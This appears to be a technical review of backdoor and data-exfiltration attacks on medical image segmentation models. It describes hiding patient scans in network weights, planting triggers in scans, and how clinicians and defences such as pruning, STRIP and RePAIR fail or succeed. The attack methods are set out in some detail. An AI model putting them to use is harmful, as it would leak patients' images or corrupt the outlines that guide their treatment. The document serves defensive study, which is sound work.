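A network's weights start out as random numbers, and training often moves them only a modest distance. Thellier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement*, replace some of those random numbers with patients' images. The attack has three stages:

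- Outside the data lake, the attacker trains an encoder that turns a slice into 512 numbers and a decoder that turns them back into a picture. Training adds noise to the numbers, so the decoder learns to cope with damaged ones. It also makes them resemble random starting weights in their average, spread and overall shape.
- Inside, the attacker encodes patients' slices, uses the results as starting weights for an ordinary network and trains it normally.
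- After export, the attacker reads the weights in the same order, divides them into groups of 512 and decodes each group.

The model file doesn't grow, and it contains no irregular bits. The number of image slices it can hold is the number of usable weights divided by 512. A 30 MB model with about 7.8 million weights can hold some 15,000 slices, or 99 brain MRI volumes of 153 slices each.

In the main tests, Thellier and colleagues filled about 10% of the model with 1,641 slices. For brain MRI, the reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.832, and the model's Dice score for tumours fell from 0.770 to 0.739. For abdominal CT, Dice hardly changed (0.815 to 0.810), but SSIM was only 0.532. They write that the attack doesn't degrade task performance, which is fair for CT, but for MRI, Dice fell by 4%, about the same as with Pixel Pirate.

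The table compares the attacks on CT and MRI segmentation models.

| Attack | Images recovered | Quality | Size of model | Effect on segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, 2022 | 100 CT or 100 MRI volumes | PSNR 38 for both | 828 MB or 692 MB | Liver Dice 0.866 instead of 0.928 |
| Pixel Pirate, 2024 | About 3,000 MRI images | Shown in pictures and a graph | 21.7 million weights | 4.2% loss |
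| Compression, 2025 | 100 CT or 100 MRI volumes | PSNR about 40 or 38 | Under 500 MB or 140 MB | None necessary if the decoder stays outside |
| Weight replacement, 2026 | 1,641 slices of CT or MRI; up to 99 MRI volumes | SSIM 0.53 or 0.83 for the 1,641 slices | 30 MB | Dice falls by 0.005 (CT) or 0.031 (MRI) |

Thellier and colleagues claim a far higher capacity than the compression attack, which they say fits only 67 MRI images or 15 CT images into the same 30 MB model. They may be comparing slices with whole volumes. In the 2025 paper, the code for an MRI volume is about a quarter of a megabyte, so half the bits of a 30 MB model would hold about 60 volumes, close to the 67 "images". The 1,641 slices amount to about 11 volumes. If the comparison does mix slices with volumes, weight replacement can hold about 50% more volumes than the compression attack when it fills the whole model, and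 its main advantage is that it is much harder to erase.

### What does weight replacement survive?

Layer-wise fine-tuning reduced the SSIM of the stolen MRI slices from 0.832 to 0.682. The same method had left almost nothing of the images stolen with the Transpose attack. SSIM would have fallen to 0.535 without the noise during the encoder's training. The defence also lowered the Dice score of a model with no hidden images by about 0.012, so a hospital that fine-tuned more aggressively would get worse masks.

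The images also survived another fine-tuning method, the removal of 40% of the weights, and the rounding of every weight to 8 or even 4 bits, though quality declined gradually each time. Rounding to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values per weight, which erases anything stored in the last bits but roughly preserves each weight's value.

It is less clear how much privacy a patient loses at an SSIM of 0.68. Large areas of black background raise the score, and all brains look somewhat alike. A decoder trained on brain scans also tends to produce a plausible brain from a badly damaged code. Thellier and colleagues don't report the SSIM between slices from two different patients, which would be the natural comparison. They say the anatomy remains recognisable, but they didn't test whether anyone could identify the patient or make a diagnosis from the reconstructions.

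DP-SGD wasn't tested either. Its privacy guarantee wouldn't cover this attack, because the guarantee assumes the starting weights contain nothing private. The noise DP-SGD adds during training might still damage the images.

A more promising defence, which they suggest but haven't tried, is to shuffle the network. Take two consecutive layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ and an activation function $\sigma$ that treats each unit separately. If $\Pi$ is a matrix that reorders the units between the layers, then

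$$W_2 \Pi^{\top} \sigma(\Pi W_1 x) = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 x)$$

The model still produces the same masks, but the attacker no longer knows which weights belong together. Even 64 units have about $10^{89}$ possible orders. An attacker could plan for this too, perhaps by marking the units in order to sort them later.

The data owner could also discard the attacker's weights and retrain the model from random weights, using code the owner has checked. This removes anything hidden in the old weights but requires a full training run.

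### Federated learning

In federated learning, every update that a hospital sends is an export, so it gives an attacker another chance to get images out.

The conference version of *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* assumes that the attacker runs the central server and sends the hospitals slightly altered training code. Each hospital then plants the backdoor in its model and sends the model back, and the server uses its triggers to retrieve the images. The researchers report that a hospital's entire dataset can leak over several rounds. According to their presentation, the server targets one hospital per round and leaves that hospital's update out of the shared model. The shared model's accuracy therefore doesn't change, and the other participants would see nothing wrong.

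Compression works here too, because the server can keep the decoder. In 2022, Li and colleagues estimated that an update of less than 100 MB could hold around 50 CT volumes, although their own code sizes suggest closer to 45.

Thellier and colleagues suggest applying their layer-wise fine-tuning either when a hospital exports its model or when the server combines the models. If the server is the attacker, only fine-tuning before export helps. The hospital would also need its own fine-tuning code, since code from the server could plant the backdoor again. Repeating the fine-tuning every round would take time and might slow the shared model's progress.

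Federated learning keeps the original files inside the hospital, and it protects patients reasonably well if the server and the training code do only what they are supposed to do. But a hospital that runs outside training code without inspecting it is trusting whoever wrote it with its patients' images.

### What could a fine-tuned foundation model hold?

A model file can carry patient images even though it contains only numbers, because digital scans are also stored as numbers. People often overlook this and treat model files as safe to share. These attacks show that a file of normal size can hold many scans, so checking the size catches only the cruder attacks that make the file unusually large.

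Weight replacement is poorly suited to a fine-tuned foundation model because it needs random starting weights. A hospital that adapts MedSAM starts from the published weights, and overwriting them would destroy what the model had learned. The attacker could instead use a newly added mask decoder, whose weights would start out random. A decoder the size of MedSAM's, with about 4 million weights, could in principle hold 7,800 slices, or about 50 brain MRI volumes.

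The last 16 bits of each weight can hold more data. MedSAM's encoder and decoder together have about 94 million weights, which gives 188 MB, enough for roughly 90 CT volumes or 700 MRI volumes at the code sizes in the 2025 paper. A hospital can erase all of this data by storing the model in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that drops those bits, usually with little effect on the masks.

Starting from a public model also helps the hospital check what it exports. If the user claims to have frozen the encoder, all its weights should match the published file exactly, and any difference needs an explanation. The layers the user trained have no published version to compare against, so hidden images would be hardest to find there.

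## What harm could a manipulated segmentation do to patients?

A false mask harms a patient only if somebody relies on it for treatment, measurement or surgery. The danger is most direct in radiotherapy, where the mask's outline determines which tissue gets a high dose. Clinicians normally check automatic outlines before using them, but in experiments they missed some errors and only partly corrected others. For most attackers, the main obstacle is still getting the trigger into a patient's scan, and anyone who can do that can usually do similar damage by simpler means.

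### Radiotherapy

A radiotherapy plan needs outlines of the target and of the organs at risk. The target is the tumour plus nearby tissue that may contain cancer cells, and planners add a safety margin around it. Organs at risk, such as the spinal cord, are those the beam should spare. Software that draws these outlines is already common. In *Contouring in transition*, a survey of 163 radiotherapy professionals in German-speaking countries, about two thirds reported using it routinely.

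If a backdoor erased part of the target, the plan would give that part too little radiation, and cancer cells there could survive. If it added a false region to the target, the beam would damage healthy tissue. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024), an outline of an organ at risk that is too small can lead to unexpected side effects, and one that is too large can force planners to compromise the dose to the tumour. A shifted outline can cause both problems, on opposite sides of the organ.

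A false organ outline also undermines the safety check that follows, because the planning software uses the same outline to calculate the organ's dose. *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system* compared automatic and manual outlines of 29 organs, with no attacker involved. Of the cases in which an organ exceeded its dose limit, 24.6% did so only with the automatic outline and 1.7% only with the manual one. If the manual outlines were right, the 24.6% were false alarms and the 1.7% were real problems hidden by the automatic outline, which is the kind of error an attacker would want to cause.

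The clinician who approves an outline, usually an oncologist, is responsible for it, and a medical physicist later reviews the plan. They would almost certainly notice an empty target, but they could overlook a single missing lymph node or an edge that is a few millimetres off. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that automatic outlines tend to have smooth edges and a plausible shape, which can make errors hard to see. Whether an error matters also depends on how steeply the dose changes nearby. Kamath, who studies automatic contouring, reports that radiation oncologists struggle to predict by eye which errors will matter.

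### Tumour size and heart function

A small error in an outline can greatly change a tumour's measured volume. Suppose a spherical lesion is 20 mm across and the model draws its outline 1 mm too far in. The radius falls from 10 mm to 9 mm, so the remaining share of the volume is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The lost volume and the Dice score are

$$1 - 0.729 \approx 27\%, \qquad \text{Dice} = \frac{2 \times 0.729}{1 + 0.729} \approx 0.84$$

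This is geometry, not a reported attack. The same shift would remove only 10% of a lesion 60 mm across.

The error matters most when doctors compare two scans. If a lesion grows from 20 mm to 22 mm in diameter, its volume rises by 33%. A backdoor that moved the outline in by 1 mm on the second scan would hide this growth, and the patient might stay on a drug that isn't working. A radiologist who measured the diameter by hand could discover the error, but could easily attribute a 2 mm difference to imprecise measurement.

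*Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software* treats outlines that are uniformly too small as clinically acceptable because they are easy to correct. That is reasonable for organ outlines that somebody will edit anyway, but only if the editor notices the error.

Erasing a lesion from the segmentation would leave it out of the patient's total tumour volume, and adding a false one could suggest that the cancer had spread. A radiologist with the previous scans would probably notice if a known lesion disappeared, but would be more likely to miss a new one that the model had never outlined.

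For the heart, doctors often use the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. If $V_{\text{full}}$ is the chamber's volume before it contracts and $V_{\text{empty}}$ its volume afterwards, then

$$\text{EF} = \frac{V_{\text{full}} - V_{\text{empty}}}{V_{\text{full}}}$$

If a heart chamber holds 120 ml when full and 72 ml when contracted, its ejection fraction is 40%, a sign of a weak heart. If a backdoor made both measured volumes 20% too small, the result would still be 40%. If it reduced only the contracted volume, to about 58 ml, the result would be 52%, close to normal. A trigger that affects every frame equally may therefore do less harm than one that affects only some of them.

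The cardiologist or sonographer can see the outline drawn over the moving heart, and might notice that the walls barely move even though the measurement looks healthy. If the attack erased the chamber, there would be no measurement, so someone would draw the outline by hand. A false region next to the chamber would raise the measured volume, but should be visible.

### Surgery

Surgeons can use a segmentation to plan an operation or as an overlay to guide them while they operate. If the mask leaves out a blood vessel, the surgeon might cut too close to it. If the tumour's outline is in the wrong place, the surgeon could leave some of the tumour behind. If the mask marks healthy tissue as tumour, the surgeon could remove it.

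Before the operation, the surgeon and radiologist have time to compare the mask with the scan. During the operation the surgeon has less time, but can see the surface of the organ and often check deeper structures with ultrasound. Organs move and change shape once surgery starts, so surgeons have good reason not to trust an overlay to the millimetre. The risk is probably greatest when a structure is hidden inside the organ and nobody checks it separately.

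### Can an attacker get a trigger into a scan?

The table compares four kinds of trigger, based on how hospitals ordinarily handle images rather than on tests in hospitals.

| Trigger | Who could place it | What could stop it | What the same person could do without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker on or beside the patient | Staff who position patients, or a visitor with brief access | Staff remove it, or it appears in too few slices | Disturb the patient's position or the equipment |
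| Text burned into the image | The operator of the machine, or anyone who can edit the file | Software crops or covers the text | Enter the wrong patient details |
| Scanner or processing artefact | Nobody, if it occurs naturally; otherwise, staff who control the settings | A software update or different settings | Make the images worse for everyone |
| Hidden pattern in the image file | An insider or intruder who can change files in the archive | Resizing or rescaling the image, or a check for altered files | Paint over a tumour, swap two scans or replace the mask |

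A physical marker that triggers a backdoor need not look suspicious in radiotherapy. For example, the planning tool in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) uses three markers on the patient's skin to find the reference point for treatment. But a backdoor that responded to ordinary markers would affect nearly every patient and soon attract attention, so the attacker would need a marker with an unusual shape or position.

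Text burned into images could allow more selective attacks. Some ultrasound images show the hospital's name, so a backdoor might in principle respond to one hospital's name without anyone altering a scan. The model would have to distinguish that name from others, which is harder than detecting whether an image contains text.

A naturally occurring trigger has to be rare enough to go unnoticed in testing, but the rarer it is, the fewer patients it affects. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends testing outlining software on at least 20 local cases for each type of treatment. If 1% of scans contain the trigger, the chance that none of the 20 does is $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. If 10% contain it, the chance is 12%.

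Someone who can edit scans can also attack a model that has no backdoor. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, added noise to ultrasound images of 31 thyroid nodules, near the edge of the predicted mask. The average Dice score fell from 0.76 to 0.47, although the images still looked much like the originals. The attacker only needed to submit images and receive masks, which some cloud services and hospital archives might allow.

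That attack takes more work per patient than a backdoor, which needs no search once it is in place. It used up to 500 queries per image and guided its search with the correct mask, which a real attacker might not have. A general-purpose attack with the same number of queries lowered Dice by only 0.01. An attacker who wants to harm one patient and can already change the archive has simpler options than a backdoor or a query-based attack.

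### How well do clinicians catch false outlines?

Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) describe the most detailed of these studies in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*. They asked 13 physicians to correct target outlines for bladder cancer. Software had transferred each outline from one scan to a later one in the same session, using one of three methods. The physicians didn't know which method had produced each outline. Guberina and colleagues measured errors where two of the methods differed by more than 5 mm and nearby landmarks showed the right position.

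In 151 of 169 comparisons, the outline that was worse before physicians corrected it was still worse afterwards. On average, 70% of the original error remained. The best physician left 43% of the error, and one physician made no overall improvement. Physicians with at least two years' experience did only slightly better than the others.

On the rest of the outline, where two of the methods typically differed by only about 2 mm, roughly 75% of the difference still remained after correction. If reviewers left 70% of a 1 mm error on the 20 mm lesion, the outline would still miss about 20% of the lesion's volume.

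These results probably overstate the problem for organs with clear edges, though an attacker could also choose a target that is difficult to outline. A bladder cancer target includes tissue that may contain invisible cancer cells, so it has no complete border to follow, and Guberina and colleagues chose places where the software had made large errors.

The safety margin made up for part of the error. Guberina and colleagues calculated the dose to the pieces of tissue that the worse of the two methods had left out. With a 3 mm margin, 38% of these pieces would have received less than 95% of the intended dose. After the physicians' corrections the figure was 23%, and a 7 mm margin reduced it to 8%. The pieces were small, typically 1.4% of the target. Errors that fall in different places each day partly cancel out, but a trigger that was present every day could leave the same piece undertreated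 throughout treatment.

Clinicians did better with organs at risk. Constantinou, Hoole and Wong (2025), in *OSAIRIS*, tested whether clinicians would correct errors included in the output of an open-source outlining tool. The clinicians removed 72% of the errors in head-and-neck outlines and 81% of those in prostate outlines. They still showed anchoring bias, meaning the first outline they saw influenced their judgement. The tool saved them about 30 minutes per head-and-neck case, and they would lose that time saving if they redrew every outline as a precaution.

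Later checks may not catch what the first reviewer misses. *Development and validation of a checklist* cites a study that found that the physicist's review before treatment was the planning step most likely to catch errors. But when Nealon and colleagues deleted ten slices from a cervical cancer target, none of the physicists who reviewed it noticed, though they thought they were testing how easy the software was to use. Only four physicists took part in this stage, and it had to be restarted because of a display fault, so the test can't give a reliable miss rate. The physicists also said they weren't used to being responsible for outlines. Their review offers little protection if each professional assumes that someone else has checked the anatomy.

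More alarms wouldn't necessarily help. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, reviewers often flagged treatment plans that had nothing wrong with them, though the test was about the size of the safety margin, not the outline itself.

The closest comparison to an erased lesion is a cancer that software misses on a mammogram. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports a study of 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI had missed the cancer. In such cases, sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 32% higher among radiologists who worked without AI. Eye-tracking results in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, apparently from the same study, show that readers with AI looked slightly less closely at these images, making 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 without AI.

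*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the effect was much larger. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with what the radiologists thought were AI ratings. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Rating a whole image differs from checking an outline, but the results suggest that expertise alone doesn't protect against a convincing error.

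Reviewers may become less careful over time. In *DETECTING AUTOMATION BIAS*, Doolan compared how much radiographers edited automatic outlines during initial testing and in routine use, and showed them interim results to discourage them from trusting the software too readily. Less editing in routine use can mean that staff have become complacent or that they have learned which corrections don't matter. A conference abstract from the European radiotherapy society, ESTRO (2026), reports that users remained somewhat alert to random errors but grew complacent about systematic ones, which would include an outline that is always slightly too small.

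*Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm* argues that human inspectors may miss large errors they seldom encounter. If so, a backdoor that activates on only a few patients would be harder to catch than one that activates often.

One older study, *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*, found no clear bias. Four oncologists judged 96 pairs of outlines and accepted 89 of those that began as automatic outlines and 85 of those drawn by hand, a difference that could easily be chance. But the study tested whether corrected outlines were good enough for ordinary use, not whether reviewers could find planted errors.

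### The January 2026 analysis of health-care poisoning

Abtahi and colleagues draw on 41 studies to conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health-care AI, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. Those figures come from laboratory experiments, many outside medicine.

For medical imaging with conventional networks, for example, they list a success rate of 70% to 95% and cite BadNets, an early paper on image classifiers. They say the tests used standard sets of everyday photographs and "some medical imaging datasets". For vision transformers, they cite a 2018 paper, which predates that type of network by two years. None of the entries in their main summary of the evidence is specifically about segmentation, though the further studies in their supplement may be more relevant.

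Abtahi and colleagues claim that the number of poisoned samples matters, not their share of the data. They base this largely on the language-model study by Souly and colleagues, and explain it by counting exposures. If a model trains on each of 250 poisoned images three to five times, that makes 750 to 1,250 exposures, however many clean images there are. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that 1,250 exposures are enough to backdoor a segmentation model.

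The evidence for Abtahi and colleagues' eight scenarios is even weaker. In one, an insider adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to a million-image training set, and the resulting model misses pneumonia in certain groups of patients. In another, 200 to 500 people pose as patients and give scripted medical histories. Abtahi and colleagues have medium confidence in five scenarios and low confidence in three. None has the direct support from health-care studies that they require for high confidence.

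Their estimates of how long an attack would go unnoticed are expert judgement and range from 6–12 months in some places to 12–24 months in others. Their argument that insiders could slip in false training data is more convincing, because a quality check designed to find accidental mistakes may miss deliberate ones.

### Has it happened?

Evidence for backdoors in medical imaging models comes from experiments in which researchers planted them. Abtahi and colleagues warn that the vulnerabilities could one day lead to "documented clinical disasters", which suggests they knew of no confirmed case in January 2026. But they reviewed attack studies, not incident reports, so their paper is poor evidence that no attack has occurred.

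The threat is probably remote. For an attack to harm a patient, a hospital would have to adopt the tampered model, and the backdoor would have to survive any fine-tuning and image processing. The trigger would then have to appear in a suitable patient's scan and produce an error that affects treatment, and the reviewers would have to miss the error. Criminals who want money can more easily steal a hospital's data or lock its computers, and an insider who wants to hurt a particular patient has more direct methods.

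No case has been confirmed, but this is limited reassurance because hospitals would probably not recognise one. The American radiotherapy society, ASTRO (2023), describes a physicist who noticed that a patient's target outline left out lymph nodes visible on another scan. Nothing suggests tampering, but an outline falsified by a backdoor could look the same. Staff would correct it and treat the patient, and would have no particular reason to investigate the model's weights. If they ran the same scan again, the error would probably return because the trigger would still be there, but an ordinary software fault would probably recur too. The supplier might then replace the model and remove the backdoor without knowing it was there.

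## Can a backdoor be detected or removed?

Defenders can't reliably detect or remove a backdoor, at least in models like SAM. When researchers tried standard defences on SAM 2, the BadVSFM backdoor stayed almost as effective as before. *RePAIR* (Brosch and Maag, 2026) reports far more success with networks that label street scenes, but its method depends on a fixed list of classes, which SAM doesn't have. Hospitals could run some simpler checks, though researchers have tested few of them against segmentation backdoors.

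### Why ordinary validation misses it

Suppose a trigger occurs naturally in 1 scan in 1,000, and a hospital tests the model on 1,000 scans. The chance that none of them contains the trigger is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

The hospital would need about 3,000 scans for a 95% chance of including at least one.

Even then, the average score would hardly change. If the model misses the organ on one scan out of 1,000, so that the Dice score for that scan falls from 0.9 to 0, the average drops by 0.0009. To notice the failure, a reviewer would have to look at the worst individual results, but a model without a backdoor also fails on some scans.

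If a backdoor's trigger never occurs naturally, testing on clean images won't reveal the backdoor, however many images are used. Defences therefore rely on other signs, such as unusual internal features or odd behaviour on altered images.

### What each defence assumes

Most of these defences come from image classification. Each relies on an assumption about how a backdoor works, and fails if the backdoor works differently.

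| Defence | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Switches off channels (groups of features) that clean images rarely activate | The backdoor uses channels of its own |
| Spectral Signatures | Finds training examples whose features stand out in one direction | Triggered examples differ from clean ones in a consistent way |
| ABL (anti-backdoor learning) | Finds training examples with unusual losses and trains the network to unlearn them | Poisoned examples are easier to learn than clean ones |
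| STRIP | Lays other pictures over an image and flags it if the output stays the same | The trigger outweighs everything else in the picture |
| TeCo | Blurs or otherwise corrupts an image and compares the outputs | Corruption affects triggered and clean images differently |
| Beatrix | Compares correlations between internal features with those for clean images | The trigger leaves a statistical trace |
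| Neural Cleanse and Segment Cleanse | Reconstruct a trigger by searching for a pattern that forces a particular output | The defender can list the outputs an attacker might want |
| PGBD | Repairs the model's activations by penalising features that shift towards the attacker's target | The defender knows what normal features for each class look like |

Spectral Signatures gives each training example $i$ a score. If $h_i$ is the example's features, $\bar{h}$ the average over all examples and $v$ the direction in which the features vary most, the score is

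$$s_i = \big((h_i - \bar{h}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender discards the examples with the highest scores and retrains. This is of little use to a hospital that downloads only the weights, because it doesn't have the training data.

For trigger reconstruction, let $r$ be a candidate pattern and $u$ the set of pixels it covers. For each possible label $t$, the defender solves

$$\min_{u,\,r}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f((1-u)\,x + u\,r),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert u \rVert_1$$

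The last term keeps the pattern small. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the network probably has a backdoor for that label. Neural Cleanse uses this approach, but it missed all six BadBone networks.

### Why masks are harder to check than labels

A defender can check a ten-class classifier by searching for a trigger ten times, once for each label. A street-scene network with 19 classes has 342 pairs of victim and target classes. SAM has no class list, and its output could be any mask. A defender could still search for a trigger that empties the mask, but that search might miss one that makes a tumour look smaller.

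Detectors that give the whole image one score can also overlook a backdoor that changes predictions in only a small region. To use STRIP on a segmentation network, researchers calculate the entropy (uncertainty) of each pixel's prediction and combine the results. Suppose a tumour covers 1% of a scan, and a trigger lowers the entropy of the tumour's pixels from 0.6 to 0. The average over the scan falls by only 0.006, which is easy to miss among the normal differences between patients.

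Prompts could make STRIP even less useful. STRIP overlays other images on the input and treats a stable output as suspicious, but a clean promptable model may also give a stable mask because the user's box stays in the same place.

### Four defences against BadVSFM

Zhang and colleagues tried clean fine-tuning, which failed, and four other defences on their backdoored SAM 2. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered frames with an empty mask, and then the mean IoU on clean frames.

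| Defence | Point prompt | Box prompt | Mask prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0%; 0.556 | 92.2%; 0.852 | 48.3%; 0.895 |
| Pruning, 5 channels | 91.5%; 0.544 | 92.3%; 0.850 | 46.7%; 0.894 |
| Pruning, 15 channels | 92.9%; 0.537 | 92.3%; 0.844 | 47.7%; 0.888 |
| Pruning, 30 channels | 98.2%; 0.538 | 96.6%; 0.843 | 42.4%; 0.888 |
| Spectral Signatures | 97.9%; 0.820 | 88.8%; 0.866 | 53.2%; 0.890 |
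| STRIP | 97.9%; 0.834 | 92.2%; 0.876 | 53.0%; 0.891 |
| PGBD | 91.5%; 0.544 | 91.9%; 0.847 | 45.3%; 0.895 |

Pruning 30 channels gave the largest improvement, about six percentage points, when the model received mask prompts. Even that could be chance, because the undefended attack scored 48.3% with mask prompts in this test and 42.7% in another test in the same study.

Pruning probably failed because of BadVSFM's design. Its encoder turns triggered frames into features like those of an ordinary picture, so the later layers may not need any channels that stay inactive on clean images. Zhang and colleagues also pruned only the last convolutional layer, while the backdoor depends mainly on the image encoder.

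The results for Spectral Signatures and STRIP are hard to interpret. Both look for suspicious examples, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many triggered frames either caught or explain why the mean IoU with point prompts rose from 0.556 to more than 0.8. Perhaps they retrained the model on the frames that passed the check, or left the flagged frames out of the score. If they left them out, the 97.9% covers only the triggered frames that got through, and STRIP could have caught many others.

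The PGBD results call for some caution too. With point prompts, they match the results for pruning five channels on all three published measures, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. PGBD also relies on typical features for each class, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it to a model without classes.

### Hiding, shrinking and compressing the trigger

Altering the trigger worked better than any of these defences, but only when the change was severe.

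| Change | Point prompt | Box prompt | Mask prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 93.1% | 42.7% |
| Half the patch hidden | 90.7% | 88.4% | 42.5% |
| Three quarters hidden | 68.1% | 66.0% | 35.7% |
| Patch at half size | 76.4% | 75.9% | 36.3% |
| Local motion blur | 73.8% | 63.0% | 27.0% |
| Patch rotated by 45° | 82.5% | 77.5% | 41.6% |
| Lower resolution | 92.8% | 90.9% | 39.3% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 98.0% | 96.8% | 76.1% |

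The backdoor emptied about two thirds of the masks produced from point or box prompts even when three quarters of the patch was hidden. Lowering the resolution made little difference, so a hospital can't rely on routine image processing to remove a trigger like this one.

Heavy compression seems to have made the attack much stronger with mask prompts. Some of the increase may be ordinary failure, because compression also degrades the image of the object the model is supposed to find. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the model returned empty masks for compressed frames without a trigger.

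### Six defences against BADSEG

In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang and colleagues tested six defences on street-scene networks. Three of them change the network. The table shows the attack success rate, here the share of victim pixels that get the attacker's label. It includes the older Influencer Backdoor Attack for comparison.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning on 10% clean data | Pruning 10% of channels | ABL |
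|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car becomes person | 93.5% | 49.0% | 93.4% | 78.0% |
| Car becomes road | 94.3% | 52.9% | 93.4% | 77.5% |
| Road becomes car | 98.4% | 58.1% | 98.0% | 89.6% |
| Pavement becomes road | 93.2% | 56.3% | 94.7% | 90.9% |
| One chosen car changes | 90.8% | 51.8% | 89.3% | 82.3% |
| Only red cars change | 92.0% | 53.9% | 90.9% | 85.7% |
| Influencer Backdoor Attack | 83.1% | 38.7% | 82.0% | 71.8% |

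Fine-tuning worked best, cutting the attack success rate by roughly 40 percentage points, but it needed enough clean data. The attack that turns cars into road still succeeded on 91% of pixels after fine-tuning on 1% of the clean data, and on 62% after fine-tuning on 5%. BadVSFM resisted fine-tuning better, probably because its attacker controls the training as well as the data.

Pruning did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a segmentation network spreads its response to the trigger over many positions and channels, so removing a few channels doesn't help.

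ABL lowered the attack success rate by 2 to 17 percentage points for the BADSEG attacks. For the four class-level attacks, it also lowered mean IoU on clean images by 4 to 11 points. Zhang and colleagues write that ABL can mitigate simpler attacks, and cite one with a success rate of 16% after the defence, but that attack's rate was only 18% before it.

The other three defences try to spot triggered images:

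- STRIP found at most 11% of them. Its AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, was between 0.43 and 0.52 for the BADSEG attacks.
- TeCo applied 15 kinds of corruption to each image and flagged large changes in the masks. At its most sensitive setting, it found 38% of triggered images for the attack that turns cars into road, and 12% to 27% for the others. The published scores imply that it also flagged about 16% of clean images. At its strictest setting, it found none.
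- Beatrix was close to guessing in nearly every test. Its best result was for the attack that turns pavement into road. When it examined only the features for cars, it found 55% of triggered images but also flagged 24% of clean ones.

According to Zhang and colleagues, these failures occur because the attack changes the labels in only part of an image, which is too little to disturb statistics for the whole image. The exception fits this explanation, since pavement and road cover a large area.

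### How RePAIR finds and restores attacked pixels

RePAIR corrects the masks and leaves the weights unchanged, without trying to recognise the trigger or remove the backdoor. This is possible because a backdoor can change a network's output more than its internal features. When the trigger is present, the network may label a car as road even though the features of the car's pixels still resemble those of other cars.

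To measure this, RePAIR averages the features of all the pixels that the network assigns to class $k$, which gives a centre $\mu_k$. It then finds the centre most similar to a pixel's own features $z(x)$:

$$\hat{c}(x) = \arg\max_k \cos\big(z(x), \mu_k\big)$$

Suppose the centre for cars is (1, 0), the centre for road is (0, 1) and a pixel has the features (0.8, 0.3). The pixel's cosine similarity is 0.94 with the car centre and 0.35 with the road centre. If the network labels the pixel as road, the label does not match the features.

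This simple version works for DeepLabV3+, a convolutional network. In SegFormer, a transformer, no single layer provides enough evidence, so RePAIR combines the similarities from several layers. It learns how to weigh them from the network's own labels, so it doesn't require correct masks.

The defence has four stages:

- **Find the attacked classes.** RePAIR examines a pool of unlabelled images, some of which may contain the trigger. It looks for a combination of classes with unusually many contradictions, such as features typical of cars on pixels labelled as road. The user doesn't have to know which classes the attacker chose.
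- **Choose reference images.** It rejects images from the pool in which the internal evidence for the victim class looks damaged. At least 24 images must remain, and they must cover at least 75% of the classes.
- **Locate the attacked pixels.** In a new image, it marks pixels with the target label whose features still resemble the victim class. Further tests look for pixels with weaker evidence, for example by checking whether the target's probability is unusually high compared with similar pixels in the reference images.
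- **Restore the label.** It moves the marked pixels' features towards those of the victim class in the reference images and runs the rest of the network again. If a pixel still gets the wrong label, RePAIR adjusts the scores of the two classes directly.

For example, a pixel might have a score of 1 for car and 4 for road, and RePAIR might require the car score to be at least 0.5 higher. The smallest sufficient correction adds 1.75 to the car score and subtracts 1.75 from the road score, making them 2.75 and 2.25. RePAIR sometimes applies only part of this correction. If it can't identify the attacked classes or find enough reference images, it does nothing.

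Brosch and Maag also derive a limit on how much of the attack can remain. Let $\eta$ be the share of successfully attacked pixels with no direct internal evidence of the victim class, $\varepsilon$ the share of located pixels that RePAIR fails to repair, and $\delta$ the share of victim pixels that RePAIR itself turns into the target class. If it has found the right classes, then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{after}} \le \text{ASR}_{\text{before}}\,\big[\eta + (1-\eta)\,\varepsilon\big] + \delta$$

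With $\eta$ = 0.02, $\varepsilon$ = 0.05 and $\delta$ = 0, an ASR of 95% would fall to at most 6.6%. If the attack has erased all the internal evidence, $\eta$ is 1 and the formula does not guarantee any improvement.

### RePAIR's results

Brosch and Maag poisoned 10% of the training images in each test. The table gives the ASR on Cityscapes before and after the defence.

| Attack | DeepLabV3+ | SegFormer |
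|---|---|---|
| Influencer, trigger near the car | 88.6% → 1.2% | 26.4% → 0% |
| Influencer, random extra labels | 97.4% → 1.0% | 28.7% → 0% |
| ConSeg | 86.2% → 1.5% | 89.2% → 0.5% |
| Object-Free Backdoor Attack | 60.8% → 1.1% | 45.3% → 0% |
| BADSEG, car becomes road | 95.5% → 2.4% | 87.4% → 0% |
| BADSEG, car becomes person | 97.0% → 1.0% | 86.2% → 0% |
| BADSEG, road becomes car | 96.9% → 0.5% | 94.1% → 0% |
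| BADSEG, pavement becomes road | 96.8% → 7.9% | 95.5% → 0.3% |

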